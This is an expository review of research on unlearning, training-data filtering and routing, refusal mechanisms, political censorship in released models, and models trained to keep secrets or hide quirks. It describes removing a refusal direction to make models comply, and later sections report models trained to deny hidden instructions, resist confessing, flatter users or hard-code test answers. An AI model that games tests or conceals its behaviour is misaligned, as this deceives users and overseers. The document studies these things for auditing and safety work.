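Two networks can give the same answers and still respond differently to retraining, as expected from the argument about training on outputs. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) produced such a pair. They trained one language model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another on the English alone. They then used distillation, which means training one model to copy another's outputs, in two ways. They fine-tuned the bilingual model until its token probabilities almost matched those of the English-only model on text in both languages, and they trained a new network, starting from random weights, to match the same probabilities.

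All three models then trained on Korean for 500 steps. The formerly bilingual model learned it quickly, while the new network learned about as slowly as the English-only model. The same thing happened with multiplication and division. The answers of a model that never saw the material are the best possible target for an unlearning method that trains on outputs, but training on them still left the knowledge in the weights.

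Developers rarely have a model that never learned the material, so Lee and colleagues used ordinary unlearned models as teachers and distilled each into a new network. The new networks resisted relearning much better than their teachers, in some cases almost as well as a model trained on filtered data. A new network has no old weights in which the knowledge could survive, and it learns only what the teacher's outputs convey. The teacher's quality matters. On arithmetic, a teacher unlearned with RMU still solved 6.8% of the problems it was meant to forget and only 62% of those it was meant to retain, and its student resisted relearning less well than the others.

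Distilling into a new network costs a great deal of computation. A cheaper version, UNDO, damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs them by distillation:

θ_start = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

Here N is random noise, β sets its size, and α sets how much of the old model to destroy. A larger α makes the model more resistant to relearning but takes longer to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60 to 80% of the computation, and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. Siddiqui and colleagues similarly found that the unlearned classifiers that best resisted relearning were those whose weights had moved furthest from the original.

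UNDO produced weaker results on a larger model. Lee and colleagues applied it with α = 0.25 to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion weights. It slowed the return of WMDP knowledge, but the model scored 4.88% lower on MMLU, a general exam benchmark, and some rival methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers attribute the weaker results to the short repair, which used text amounting to 0.015% of the original pretraining data.

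### Filtering the training data

A developer can also remove the material before training starts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-weight models on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. They had a language model extract key terms from the papers behind WMDP's biology questions, then dropped every document that contained at least two of them. This removed about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9% in a shorter final phase. A less strict version passed the flagged documents in the final phase to a classifier, which kept about half of them. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of ability outside biology.

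The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of threat-related text, over ten times as much as the best earlier safeguards. Circuit breaking, the method used for comparison, trains a model to scramble its activations when it processes text about a forbidden topic. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, because the suppressed knowledge was still in the model. The same fine-tuning didn't raise the filtered models' scores at all, because they had never learned the biology and harmless text couldn't teach it to them.

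In one recovery test, O'Brien and colleagues searched for changes to the filtered models' activations that would produce correct answers, and the models' multiple-choice scores rose. The scores did not rise on a version of the test where the models could not compare the options. The researchers suspect that the changes brought out general tricks for multiple-choice tests. An investigator who saw the same rise in an unlearned model might mistake it for recovered knowledge.

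Resistance to 300 million tokens of fine-tuning also offers limited reassurance because, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect getting good training material to be harder than running more steps, since WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make. They also trained their unfiltered model only until it got about 50% on the WMDP biology questions, so the filter had less knowledge to keep out than it would in a leading model.

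Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25%, with no significant drop on the harmless tests. The filter thus removed a third of the model's small advantage over guessing. The researchers left resistance to fine-tuning for later work. Adding a second classifier, the most accurate one on artificial test documents, slightly increased the model's harmful knowledge, so accuracy on artificial documents was a poor guide to how well a classifier would filter real ones.

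Filtering whole documents is imprecise, because a news story may contain only one sentence of medicine. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. The largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. To catch up with the unfiltered model, it needed 13 times as many tokens of medical fine-tuning as an RMU model did. Document filtering raised this requirement only 1.5-fold. Scores fell slightly in biology but not in other subjects.

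These models still answered medical questions. Some answers got stuck in a loop, such as one that called bone cysts a type of bacteria and then repeated the word "bacteria" over and over. Others were mostly coherent but false, so a model can give a confident false answer without concealing any knowledge. The models could also be trained to refuse. After the same refusal training, models trained on data with medical tokens removed refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, apparently because they could distinguish unfamiliar text from familiar text.

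### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Filtering depends on labels, and the whole network learns from any dangerous text the filter misses. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to control where a network stores what it learns, by blocking updates from chosen data to chosen weights. The developer can then delete the part that holds the unwanted knowledge.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined this into a method called SGTM. It reserves a small group of weights in each layer for the unwanted topic and treats three kinds of text differently:

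- Text labelled as the topic updates only the reserved weights.
- Text labelled as general passes through the network with the reserved weights set to zero, so the rest learns to work without them.
- Unlabelled text updates everything as usual.

After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero. The remaining weights learn little from unlabelled text on the topic, because the reserved weights, once they specialise in it, absorb most of the information in such text. In a test that removed Spanish from a bilingual model with 64 million weights, the remaining weights learned only as much from 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000, less than 1% as many.

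The researchers also removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. The model then needed 92 million tokens of biology to return to the level of an unfiltered one. A model trained with the strictest filter they tried needed the same amount, while one treated with RMU needed only 13 million. Their method used about 5 or 6% more computation to reach the same general ability.

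In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues scaled the idea up to 5 billion weights with GRAM, a method that gives each topic its own removable module. They used modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code, each of which can be kept or deleted, so one training run produces sixteen possible models. Deleting a module removed knowledge nearly as well as filtering and had little effect on general performance. Fine-tuning on malicious data brought back little more knowledge than it did in filtered models, whereas a model trained to unlearn the material by flattening its answer probabilities recovered almost completely. When half the training data had no labels, GRAM removed more than filtering did. However, according to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the tests measured only how well the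 models predicted text, and the company has not used the method in any Claude model.

All of these methods require training from scratch. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, instead tried to move knowledge a model had already learned. They used mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and a router picks a few for each token. Their method, REX, adds eight experts to each layer, trains them on hazardous text while training the original experts on general text, and then deletes the new experts. A light round of RMU then targets the hazardous knowledge that remains. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions before and after fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of instructions, with the life-science sets removed.

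| Model | Original | REX, before | REX, after | RMU alone, before | RMU alone, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 (35 billion weights) | 83.2% | 32.4% | 42.8% | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 29.6% | 55.0% | 37.4% | 82.0% |
| Gemma 4 (26 billion weights) | 78.9% | 33.6% | 41.3% | 29.2% | 60.8% |

REX clearly does better than RMU, but it does not fully remove the knowledge. On Intern-S2, deleting the new experts lowered accuracy only from 79.4% to 64.3%, and the RMU step caused the rest of the drop. Fine-tuning without life-science material then raised accuracy to 55.0%, so much of the apparent removal was suppression. The new experts were also attached during fine-tuning and deleted afterwards, along with whatever they had absorbed. The table therefore shows the effect of a developer finishing its own model's training, which is an easier test than an outsider retraining the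 published model. Qwen3.5's MMLU score fell from 82.4% to 77.2% before fine-tuning, mostly on biology and health questions.

### Supplying what the model lacks

A model that lacks a fact can still use it when someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and their filtered models answered well when the abstract was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking made the models fail even with the abstract, but no defence they tried held up against fine-tuning combined with text supplied in the prompt. So filtering offers little protection for information that a search tool can find.

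Rathi and Radford warn that a large enough model might still learn a dangerous skill from the few passages that slip past a filter, or from a few examples in its prompt. Both they and Roland and colleagues found that removal worked better in larger models when each was compared with an unfiltered model of the same size, but the larger GRAM models still knew more about the removed topics than the smaller ones. O'Brien has since written on the forum LessWrong that aggressive filtering will not hold up as capabilities improve, and that he worries companies treat it as a robust solution. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of its open-weights model.

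### Behaviour that comes from the reward

Filtering training data has worked much less well on behaviour than on facts. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that other researchers had trained on data with toxic and harmful text removed, and found that these models were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than models trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests needs no precise knowledge and can arise without such documents.

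Reward hacking is even harder to filter out. A model needs only ordinary programming knowledge to hard-code the expected outputs of a test, and it can learn to do this by trial and error during reinforcement learning. Even if a developer deleted every description of cheating from the pretraining data, the reward would still reinforce it. Distillation would not help if the teacher cheats without saying so, because the student would learn to do the same. Gradient routing might confine cheating to removable weights, but only if the developer could label enough of it during training, and hidden cheating would go unlabelled.

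The closest thing to a never-trained baseline for cheating learned from a faulty reward is a copy of the model trained on a reward that cannot be exploited, like Yan and Hewitt's controls. The copy shows how often the model cheats without the faulty reward, though it could still learn to cheat if a later reward encouraged it.

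## Refusal and censorship in released models

Researchers studying a released model rarely have a copy that never learned the material, and developers seldom publish the training that taught the model to withhold it. Most of the evidence therefore comes from questioning the same model under different conditions. It mainly concerns refusal of dangerous requests, which nearly all major developers train, and political censorship, which researchers have documented most fully in models from China.

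### How refusal works inside a model

*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) describes an exception, Tulu-3, whose makers published their training data. They used ordinary fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks such as maths and code. The safety examples cover 36 topics, including fraud and invasion of privacy, but also unanswerable questions and requests for kinds of output the model cannot produce. A reply such as "I can't help with that" may therefore mean either that the model is withholding something or that it is unable to do what was asked.

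Safety refusals may look different inside the network from refusals over missing abilities or unclear requests. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the activations behind 11 kinds of refusal and reports that safety refusals resembled each other more than they resembled these other refusals.

That work revises an earlier and simpler picture. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, took a model's average activation on harmful prompts and subtracted its average on harmless ones:

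r = mean h(harmful prompts) − mean h(harmless prompts)

Removing the component of every activation along r made chat models begin to comply with harmful instructions, though they had previously refused nearly all of the 100 tested. Adding r made the models refuse harmless requests. Removing this component supplied no dangerous knowledge, so whatever the models then disclosed must have been in them already. The direction behaved much like the gate in the toy network described earlier.

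Researchers still compute refusal directions in this way, as in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), but few would now say there is only one. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reviews two of the main revisions to that idea. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that recognising a harmful request and refusing it are separate mechanisms, so a prompt that prevents the refusal can leave the recognition intact. In the comparison of 11 kinds of refusal, each kind had its own direction, although pushing a model along any of them had much the same effect.

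Another early finding concerned the position of words in the answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, showed that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens. The arithmetic of training allows this, because the log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens:

log π(y|x) = Σ log π(yₜ | x, earlier tokens)

If training lowers the probability of an unsafe answer's first token from 0.5 to 0.0005, the whole answer becomes a thousand times less probable, even if every later token is as likely as before once the answer has begun.

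Safety training can affect more than the first few tokens of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how strongly training suppresses each token of an unsafe answer. The average suppression between positions 20 and 100 was 3.3 after standard DPO and 9.0 after a staged version of the training. A model trained in stages is harder to push past its opening refusal, but the measure covers only word probabilities and cannot show whether the knowledge is gone. The model also seems to keep recognizing harm after it stops refusing. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found a clear signal of harmfulness in the activations even deep into an answer, provided the researchers inserted the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn.

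### Political censorship

China's rules on generative AI give developers a reason to train models not to reveal some information. According to Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), the rules have banned content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image since August 2023. Developers must pass a security assessment before release, and they must screen and retrain their models to prevent illegal content.

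Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, in 100 conversations each. When they asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36%. The five American models refused at most 2.8%. DeepSeek's answers were also completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6 to 10% for the American models, though two of the Chinese models were no less accurate than the American ones.

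Models developed outside China also censor political topics. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models about political figures. They found both refusals and selective omissions in all three groups, mostly suited to the developer's home audience.

Counting refusals can miss most of a model's censorship. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that DeepSeek-R1 censored but three other models did not treat as harmful. R1 refused only 2.7% of them and gave a stock answer favourable to China to the other 97.3%.

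Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, looked for information that R1 included in its reasoning but left out of its answers, using 646 topics that Chinese authorities had censored. Twelve topics produced an error message or a blank, some of them from the company's interface rather than the model. For another 72, or 11%, the reasoning contained words from the question but the answer contained none of them. Matching words is a crude test, since an answer can use synonyms, but none of the 20 harmless comparison topics produced this pattern.

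R1's reasoning can also be missing altogether. Every censored answer that Naseh and colleagues collected had an empty reasoning section. Rager and colleagues found the same in 96% of refusals by a 70-billion-parameter version of R1. But when they forced the reasoning to be empty on 100 harmless requests, the model refused only three, so empty reasoning seems to accompany censorship but cause little of it.

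### Ninety questions to censored models

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of what such models still know. It mainly covers two open-weight models from Alibaba, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which have about 32 billion and 8 billion weights.

Casademunt and colleagues generated 960 questions on 12 topics, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, the religious movement Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. They kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, used ten to tune their methods and tested on the other 90. Their scoring ranked refusals above false answers, so the selected questions tend to be ones the model answered falsely rather than refused. The results therefore do not show how often these models censor political questions in general.

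To get reference facts, the researchers collected 20 answers to each question from GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model that answers these questions freely. They split the answers into single claims, kept those that appeared at least three times and had another model check them. This left more than 1,500 facts. A grading model then judged whether each answer from a censored model stated, left out or contradicted each fact.

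The table shows the main ways the Qwen3 models withheld facts, next to a largely truthful answer. Three of the answers concern the relatives of Liu Xiaobo, a dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010 while in prison.

| Kind of answer | Question | Content of the answer | Facts stated | Facts contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Reported restrictions on Tibetan Buddhism | The model cannot provide specific information at this time | 0 | 0 |
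| Omission | Treatment of Liu's relatives | They were "affected to a certain extent", but the details are hard to describe | 3 | 0 |
| False statement | Treatment of Liu's relatives | They faced no special treatment or restriction | 0 | 14 |
| Largely truthful | Treatment of Liu's relatives | They faced scrutiny and monitoring | 10 | 0 |

Qwen3-32B gave both the false and the truthful answers about Liu's relatives, in response to the same question and without any attempt at elicitation. The model could evidently produce the facts, so the false answer is a distortion and not simply an error.

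### Recovering the censored facts

Casademunt and colleagues tried several ways to get the models to state more. In honesty training, they fine-tuned each model on conversations in which an assistant answers a question, sometimes deceptively, and a user then asks whether the answer was honest and unbiased. The model learned to answer this follow-up question truthfully. In one example, the assistant plays a language coach told to focus on test scores and keep that focus private. None of the conversations concerned the censored topics.

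They also put 16 unrelated questions with truthful answers in the prompt, presented the question as plain text instead of a chat, and used models modified to remove the refusal direction. In another method, they had the model continue the user's side of the conversation, which had worked on models that researchers had trained to keep a secret. The table pools ten answers per question. A fact counts as stated if the model stated it more often than it contradicted it.

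| Method | 32B: stated | 32B: contradicted | 8B: stated | 8B: contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questioning | 68.8% | 22.2% | 26.5% | 43.8% |
| Honesty training | 77.3% | 16.6% | 73.2% | 20.2% |
| Truthful examples in the prompt | 85.9% | 8.3% | 49.7% | 37.9% |
| Plain text | 85.1% | 7.5% | 60.9% | 22.1% |
| Refusal direction removed | 85.7% | 9.0% | 42.5% | 38.0% |
| Continuing the user's turn | 53.6% | 21.0% | 18.4% | 20.7% |
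| GPT-4.1 mini, for comparison | 97.8% | 0.8% | 97.8% | 0.8% |

Honesty training raised the share of facts recovered from the smaller model from about 26% to 73%. The training conversations did not contain these facts, so the model must have had most of them already. The reasoning is the same as in Deeb and Roger's relearning test, where retraining on some facts brought back others. Qwen3-32B, itself a censored model, wrote the training answers, so the facts could not have come from a Western model.

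The 73% probably overstates how much an ordinary user would learn from the smaller model, because a fact counts if it appears in just one of ten answers and no other answer contradicts it. A single answer from the trained model contained 52% of the facts on average, up from 14%.

Some of the gain may also come from informed guessing. A model that has stopped defending the government could guess that a dissident's relatives came under surveillance. One Qwen3-32B answer called Liu's wife Zhu Yu instead of Liu Xia, yet the grader credited it with ten facts. Scoring names and dates separately would show how much guessing contributes.

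Results from larger models make it less likely that guessing explains the whole effect. Under ordinary questioning, a later version of DeepSeek-R1 stated 26% of the facts and contradicted 25%. When the prompt included 16 unrelated questions and the model's own truthful answers, it stated 92% and contradicted 4%. The added text changed no weights, so the knowledge counts as withheld even by Dingeto's narrower definition. Two other large Chinese models, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B, also stated far more of the facts when given the questions as plain text.

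These methods may work by weakening the censorship more than by encouraging honesty. Adding random chat to the prompt also made answers more truthful, as did fine-tuning on Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and replies. But the benefit of fine-tuning disappeared when DeepSeek rewrote the Alpaca replies, so fine-tuning on arbitrary data is not enough.

Having the models continue the user's turn backfired with both. The smaller one tended to stop after a few words, and the larger one usually gave another censored answer. A system prompt asking the smaller model to act as a neutral encyclopedia did little to improve the facts it stated and raised its refusals from 18% to 35% of answers.

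Removing the refusal direction reduced refusals to below 1% in both models, but its effect on false answers was mixed. The share of answers with at least one contradicted fact fell from 37% to 23% in the larger model and rose from 45% to 58% in the smaller one. So at least in the smaller model, something other than the refusal direction produces the false answers. No method reduced either model's falsehoods to the level of GPT-4.1 mini.

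### Judging their own answers

Casademunt and colleagues also asked the censored models to judge their own earlier answers, presented as the work of another model. They measured balanced accuracy, for which guessing gives 50%. Qwen3-32B scored 86%, close to GPT-4.1 mini's 92% on the same answers. The smaller model scored 83% on its own answers, and GPT-4.1 mini scored 96% on them.

Asking the models directly whether their last answer contained inaccurate or biased statements worked less well. Qwen3-32B scored 75% and the smaller model 34%, which is worse than guessing. The smaller model reported problems in 52% of its truthful answers but in only 21% of its untruthful ones. It could tell the two kinds apart when the answers seemed to be someone else's, so its failure to flag its own untruthful answers does not show that it believed them.

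High scores on this test are weaker evidence of factual knowledge than facts recovered from the model. Casademunt and colleagues asked whether an answer was accurate, unbiased and not evasive, and a model can recognise official phrasing without knowing what happened. They also left out ambiguous answers, which made the task easier.

### Withheld facts or biased training data

Recovering a fact shows that the network contains it, but not why the model leaves it out of ordinary answers. The developers have not published how they trained the models, and a model may repeat an official falsehood simply because it appeared often in the training data.

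In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) show that such text is common. They matched 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents in a large open collection of web pages to news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. After they trained Llama 2 on only 6,400 scripted news articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. A model trained on both state media and foreign reporting may have learned both accounts, and the form of the question may influence which one it gives.

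However, biased data is unlikely to explain all of the censorship. Naseh and colleagues kept only prompts that R1 censored, and DeepSeek-V3, a general model that contributed to R1's training, censored only about 13% of them. This selection exaggerates the gap between the models, but V3 should still have censored far more of the prompts if shared training data were the only cause.

Pan and Xu tested the same explanation by also asking their questions in English. Refusals fell, as expected if Chinese-language data contributes, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. The gap between countries also shrank on less sensitive topics. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study that predated the 2023 rules, refused least. Pan and Xu caution that their comparison is observational and that ChatGLM's academic origins might explain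 its lower rate.

A small amount of training can produce such censorship. In a controlled experiment, Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned an earlier Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples plus 30 censored answers about Taiwan. The model then censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan and began to censor other sensitive topics. Its maths and science scores were about the same as when it was trained without the censored answers. Thirty examples are unlikely to have erased what the model knew about Taiwan, though the researchers did not try to recover it.

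Training to undo censorship can be superficial too. The American company Perplexity retrained R1 to answer questions on about 300 censored topics and released the result as R1-1776. R1-1776 censored none of its answers to Naseh and colleagues' prompts. But Rager and colleagues found that refusals in line with the Chinese government's positions returned in the 70-billion-weight version when its weights were stored at lower precision. The retraining had apparently suppressed the censorship without removing it.

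It is well established that the models retained the facts that Casademunt and colleagues recovered, and training against disclosure is the most likely main reason the models withheld them. The facts that a model kept contradicting are harder to interpret. The model may never have learned them, or the methods may have been too weak to elicit them.

### When silence is all the developer wants

If a developer wants only to stop a model from explaining how to make a nerve agent, refusal training succeeds when the model reliably declines, even if it still has the knowledge. The underlying chemistry also helps the model explain how to treat exposure, and some of it may help the model recognise a dangerous request. The relevant test for a hosted chatbot is therefore how often it reveals dangerous details when people try hard to obtain them. Finding the knowledge inside the model with a probe does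 not by itself show that the refusal training failed.

Whether a model withholds information by refusing or by answering falsely still matters. A user who gets a refusal knows to look elsewhere, but one who reads the false claim that Liu's relatives faced no restrictions has no reason to. A developer who counts only disclosures would score the two responses equally. Trying to reduce refusals could also produce more false answers, as happened with the smaller Qwen model.

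Training a model to withhold information is a much weaker safeguard once its developer publishes the weights. Casademunt and colleagues, for example, could use copies of the Qwen models that other people had already put online with the refusal direction removed.

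## Models given a secret, by training or by instruction

The censored models may never have contained the facts that researchers could not recover. Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by planting a secret in a model themselves and checking every guess against it.

### A word the model may not say

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) adapted the party game Taboo in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*. They fine-tuned 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with about 9 billion weights, to each give hints about one common noun without saying it. The noun appeared in neither the training conversations nor the prompt, so each model could learn its secret only from the hints it was trained to give.

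The training examples never contained the model's word, but nothing in the training penalised the model for saying it. The user in the examples also never guessed correctly, so the assistant always rejected the guess, and the models learned not to confirm even a correct guess.

The researchers compared ways of reading the word from the model's activations with ways of getting it from the model's replies. One internal method, the logit lens, takes the matrix W that normally scores possible next tokens at the last layer and applies it early, to the activation h at a middle layer ℓ:

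p_ℓ = softmax(W · norm(h_ℓ))

Here norm rescales the activation and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is roughly what the model would write if it stopped computing at that layer. In the model whose word was "smile", the probability of "smile" peaked between layers 30 and 37 as the model wrote its hints, but the word never appeared in the text.

The other internal method uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of thousands:

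h ≈ Σ a_f d_f

Each d_f is a fixed direction, and most of the strengths a_f are zero. Many features match something a person can recognise, and one responded strongly to "smile" during the hints.

Cywiński and colleagues gave each method ten prompts per model and counted a success if it found the word at least once. Direct questions never worked, and adversarial prompts worked on fewer than a fifth of the models. The logit lens and the SAE each found 35% of the words with one candidate per prompt. With five candidates, the logit lens found 75% and the SAE 55%. The simplest method was the most successful, with a second language model reading the hints and correctly guessing 95% of the words. A model that has to use its secret in its answers reveals much of it, as the assistant in the Heron example does when it recommends a short lease.

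### Three secrets and an auditor

In their later study, Cywiński and colleagues added two secrets that are harder to guess from ordinary replies. One was the user's gender. In the training examples, the version of the model that assumes a female user recommends 18 milligrams of iron a day, and the version that assumes a male user recommends 8. Each version's secret is a fixed belief about all its users, not something it infers about each one.

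The other secret was an instruction in the prompt, written in Base64, a standard way of encoding text as letters and digits. For example, a user might ask when smartphones first appeared, and the encoded instruction would tell the model to answer like a telegram. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B, a larger Meta model, to follow such instructions without decoding or revealing them.

They also retrained the word-game models, this time with explicit examples of refusing to reveal the word. Before testing any recovery method, they checked that the models used their secrets. All three kinds of model did so about as well as the original models did when given the secret in the prompt.

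A smaller language model then acted as auditor. It was given the kind of secret to look for, a question, the reply and the output of one recovery method. The table shows the results for questions that pressed the model to reveal its secret. The figures for the word and the gender are percentages of correct guesses. Those for the instruction are similarity scores out of 100 for the best of five guesses.

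| What the auditor saw | Word | Encoded instruction | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and reply only | 1 | 13 | 50 |
| With logit lens | 4 | 21 | 66 |
| With words closest to the activations | 3 | 52 | 58 |
| With descriptions of SAE features | 1 | 26 | 87 |
| With a reply that the researchers had begun | 4 | 96 | 95 |
| With a user's message written by the model | 7 | 97 | 98 |

The response-based methods in the last two rows clearly did best on the instruction and the gender. Having the model write the user's side of the conversation backfired on the censored Qwen models. One possible explanation, which Cywiński and colleagues take from earlier work, is that fine-tuning ties secrecy mainly to the assistant's role. Censorship learned over longer and more varied training may not be confined to that role.

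No internal method did best on every secret. Descriptions of SAE features worked well for gender, where many features bear on the same idea. They helped much less with the encoded instructions, where comparing activations directly with words was the best internal method. Cywiński and colleagues ranked SAE features by

score(f) = average activation × log(1/d_f)

where d_f is now the share of ordinary text on which the feature is active. A feature active on one token in 10,000 counts four times as much as an equally strong one active on one in ten. This filters out features that respond to nearly everything.

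Almost no auditing method worked on the word game. A model can decline to reveal a word without representing it internally at that moment, so an internal method may have nothing to read. When the model was asked for hints instead, the logit lens raised the auditor's success from 42% to 84%. Failing to find knowledge with an internal method is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it, unless the model is doing something that requires that knowledge.

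Forcing the start of a reply also failed on the word game, apparently because training had suppressed one English word. Asking for the word in another language worked notably better. The models still had the concept, and training had mostly blocked one way of expressing it.

### Declining, denying and giving it away

When asked for the word, a word-game model replies that it cannot reveal it and offers a hint. This reply is truthful, but it confirms that there is a word to find. A gender model instead gives a false denial.

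The encoded instructions were like small confidential prompts. A developer can keep the wording of such an instruction private, but its effect still shows in the model's answers. A reply full of the word "STOP", for example, reveals an instruction to write telegrams even if the model refuses to discuss it. On ordinary questions, an auditor that saw only the question and the reply scored 24 out of 100.

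In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave a version of Anthropic's Claude a confidential system prompt, which is text that a developer places before the user's first message. They instructed the model to act out an unusual behaviour, offer innocent explanations if users noticed, and deny having hidden instructions. Under adversarial questioning, it still confessed often enough to give the researchers examples of confessions for later training. The questioners could write the opening of some of its replies, so this was a harder test than most users could set.

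A model can protect the contents of a prompt by declining to share them. If the developer also wants to keep the prompt's existence secret, a refusal can reveal it. Suppose one assistant in ten has a confidential prompt. If assistants with such a prompt decline to discuss their instructions 95% of the time and the others do so 5% of the time, a user who receives a refusal should infer a 68% chance that there is a confidential prompt. If every assistant declines equally often, the chance stays at 10%. A developer can therefore hide the existence of a prompt without training the model to lie, provided that the model gives the same refusal when it has no confidential prompt. The drawback is that assistants with no secret become less forthcoming about themselves.

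A denial hides more from a trusting user, but it requires the developer to reward the model for a false statement. It also makes the model's other statements about itself harder to rely on. If a model has been trained to say "I have no hidden instructions," an investigator learns nothing from hearing it.

### Hidden behaviours and training against confession

AuditBench contains 56 models that hide a behaviour instead of a fact. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 with one of 14 quirks. One version flatters users, another favours Russia's geopolitical interests, and a third hard-codes the answers to impossible programming tests and presents them as complete solutions. Half the models learned their quirk from conversations that demonstrated it, and half from 40,000 invented documents that described it.

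All the models trained on documents frequently admitted their quirk at this stage, even though the researchers had specified in the prompt for generating the documents that PRISM-4 denies it. Most of the models trained on demonstrations did not reliably admit theirs. Some may have been unable to, since a model can pick up a habit from examples without learning to describe it. The assistant in the demonstrations had also been instructed never to admit the quirk, so the models may have copied its denials.

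The researchers then trained every model not to confess. They collected conversations in which an automated interrogator had extracted a confession, and they rewrote the model's replies to remove it. One method was ordinary fine-tuning on the rewritten replies. The other, KTO, also used the original confessions as examples to avoid, so it penalised disclosure directly. Both methods made confessions much rarer, and KTO had the larger effect.

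The finished weights are a sum:

θ = θ_Llama + Δ_quirk + Δ_silence

Sheshadri and colleagues held Δ_quirk fixed while they trained Δ_silence, and they included 1,000 conversations that displayed the quirk. Because these measures ensured that the quirks survived, AuditBench cannot show whether a behaviour would survive a penalty on confession without them, though it can show how much harder such a penalty makes the behaviour to find.

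An AI investigator questioned each model, sometimes with an extra tool, and then listed ten guesses about the quirk. The investigator succeeded if any guess was right, which happened in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone. Across all tools, the average success rate was 51.3% for models that had learned from documents and received the milder treatment, and 22.2% for models that had learned from demonstrations and received KTO.

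These two groups differ in how they learned the quirk and in how they learned to hide it, so the training against confession explains only part of the gap. The most successful tool, which has the model continue many pieces of plain text outside the chat format, allows a cleaner comparison. Among models trained on documents, the investigator using this tool found the quirk in 86.6% of runs after the milder treatment and 82.6% after KTO, so the stronger treatment added little protection. Among models trained on demonstrations, the best tools helped modestly after the milder treatment and hardly at all after KTO. How well a model conceals a quirk therefore depends partly on how it learned the quirk.

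The KTO models may also be harder to audit because their training damaged them in other ways. The researchers fixed a bug that had made some of the models write the user's replies, then checked three of them. Those three kept about 95% of their ability to follow instructions, but sometimes went off topic or made up facts about themselves.

Training models not to confess their quirks did not hide those that appear in everyday replies, such as flattery and self-promotion. The investigator reliably found these through conversation. Quirks that depend on a particular setting were harder to find. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally, and the investigator rarely discovered this by asking questions. But when the model wrote users' messages, it invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which led the investigator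 to the quirk in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

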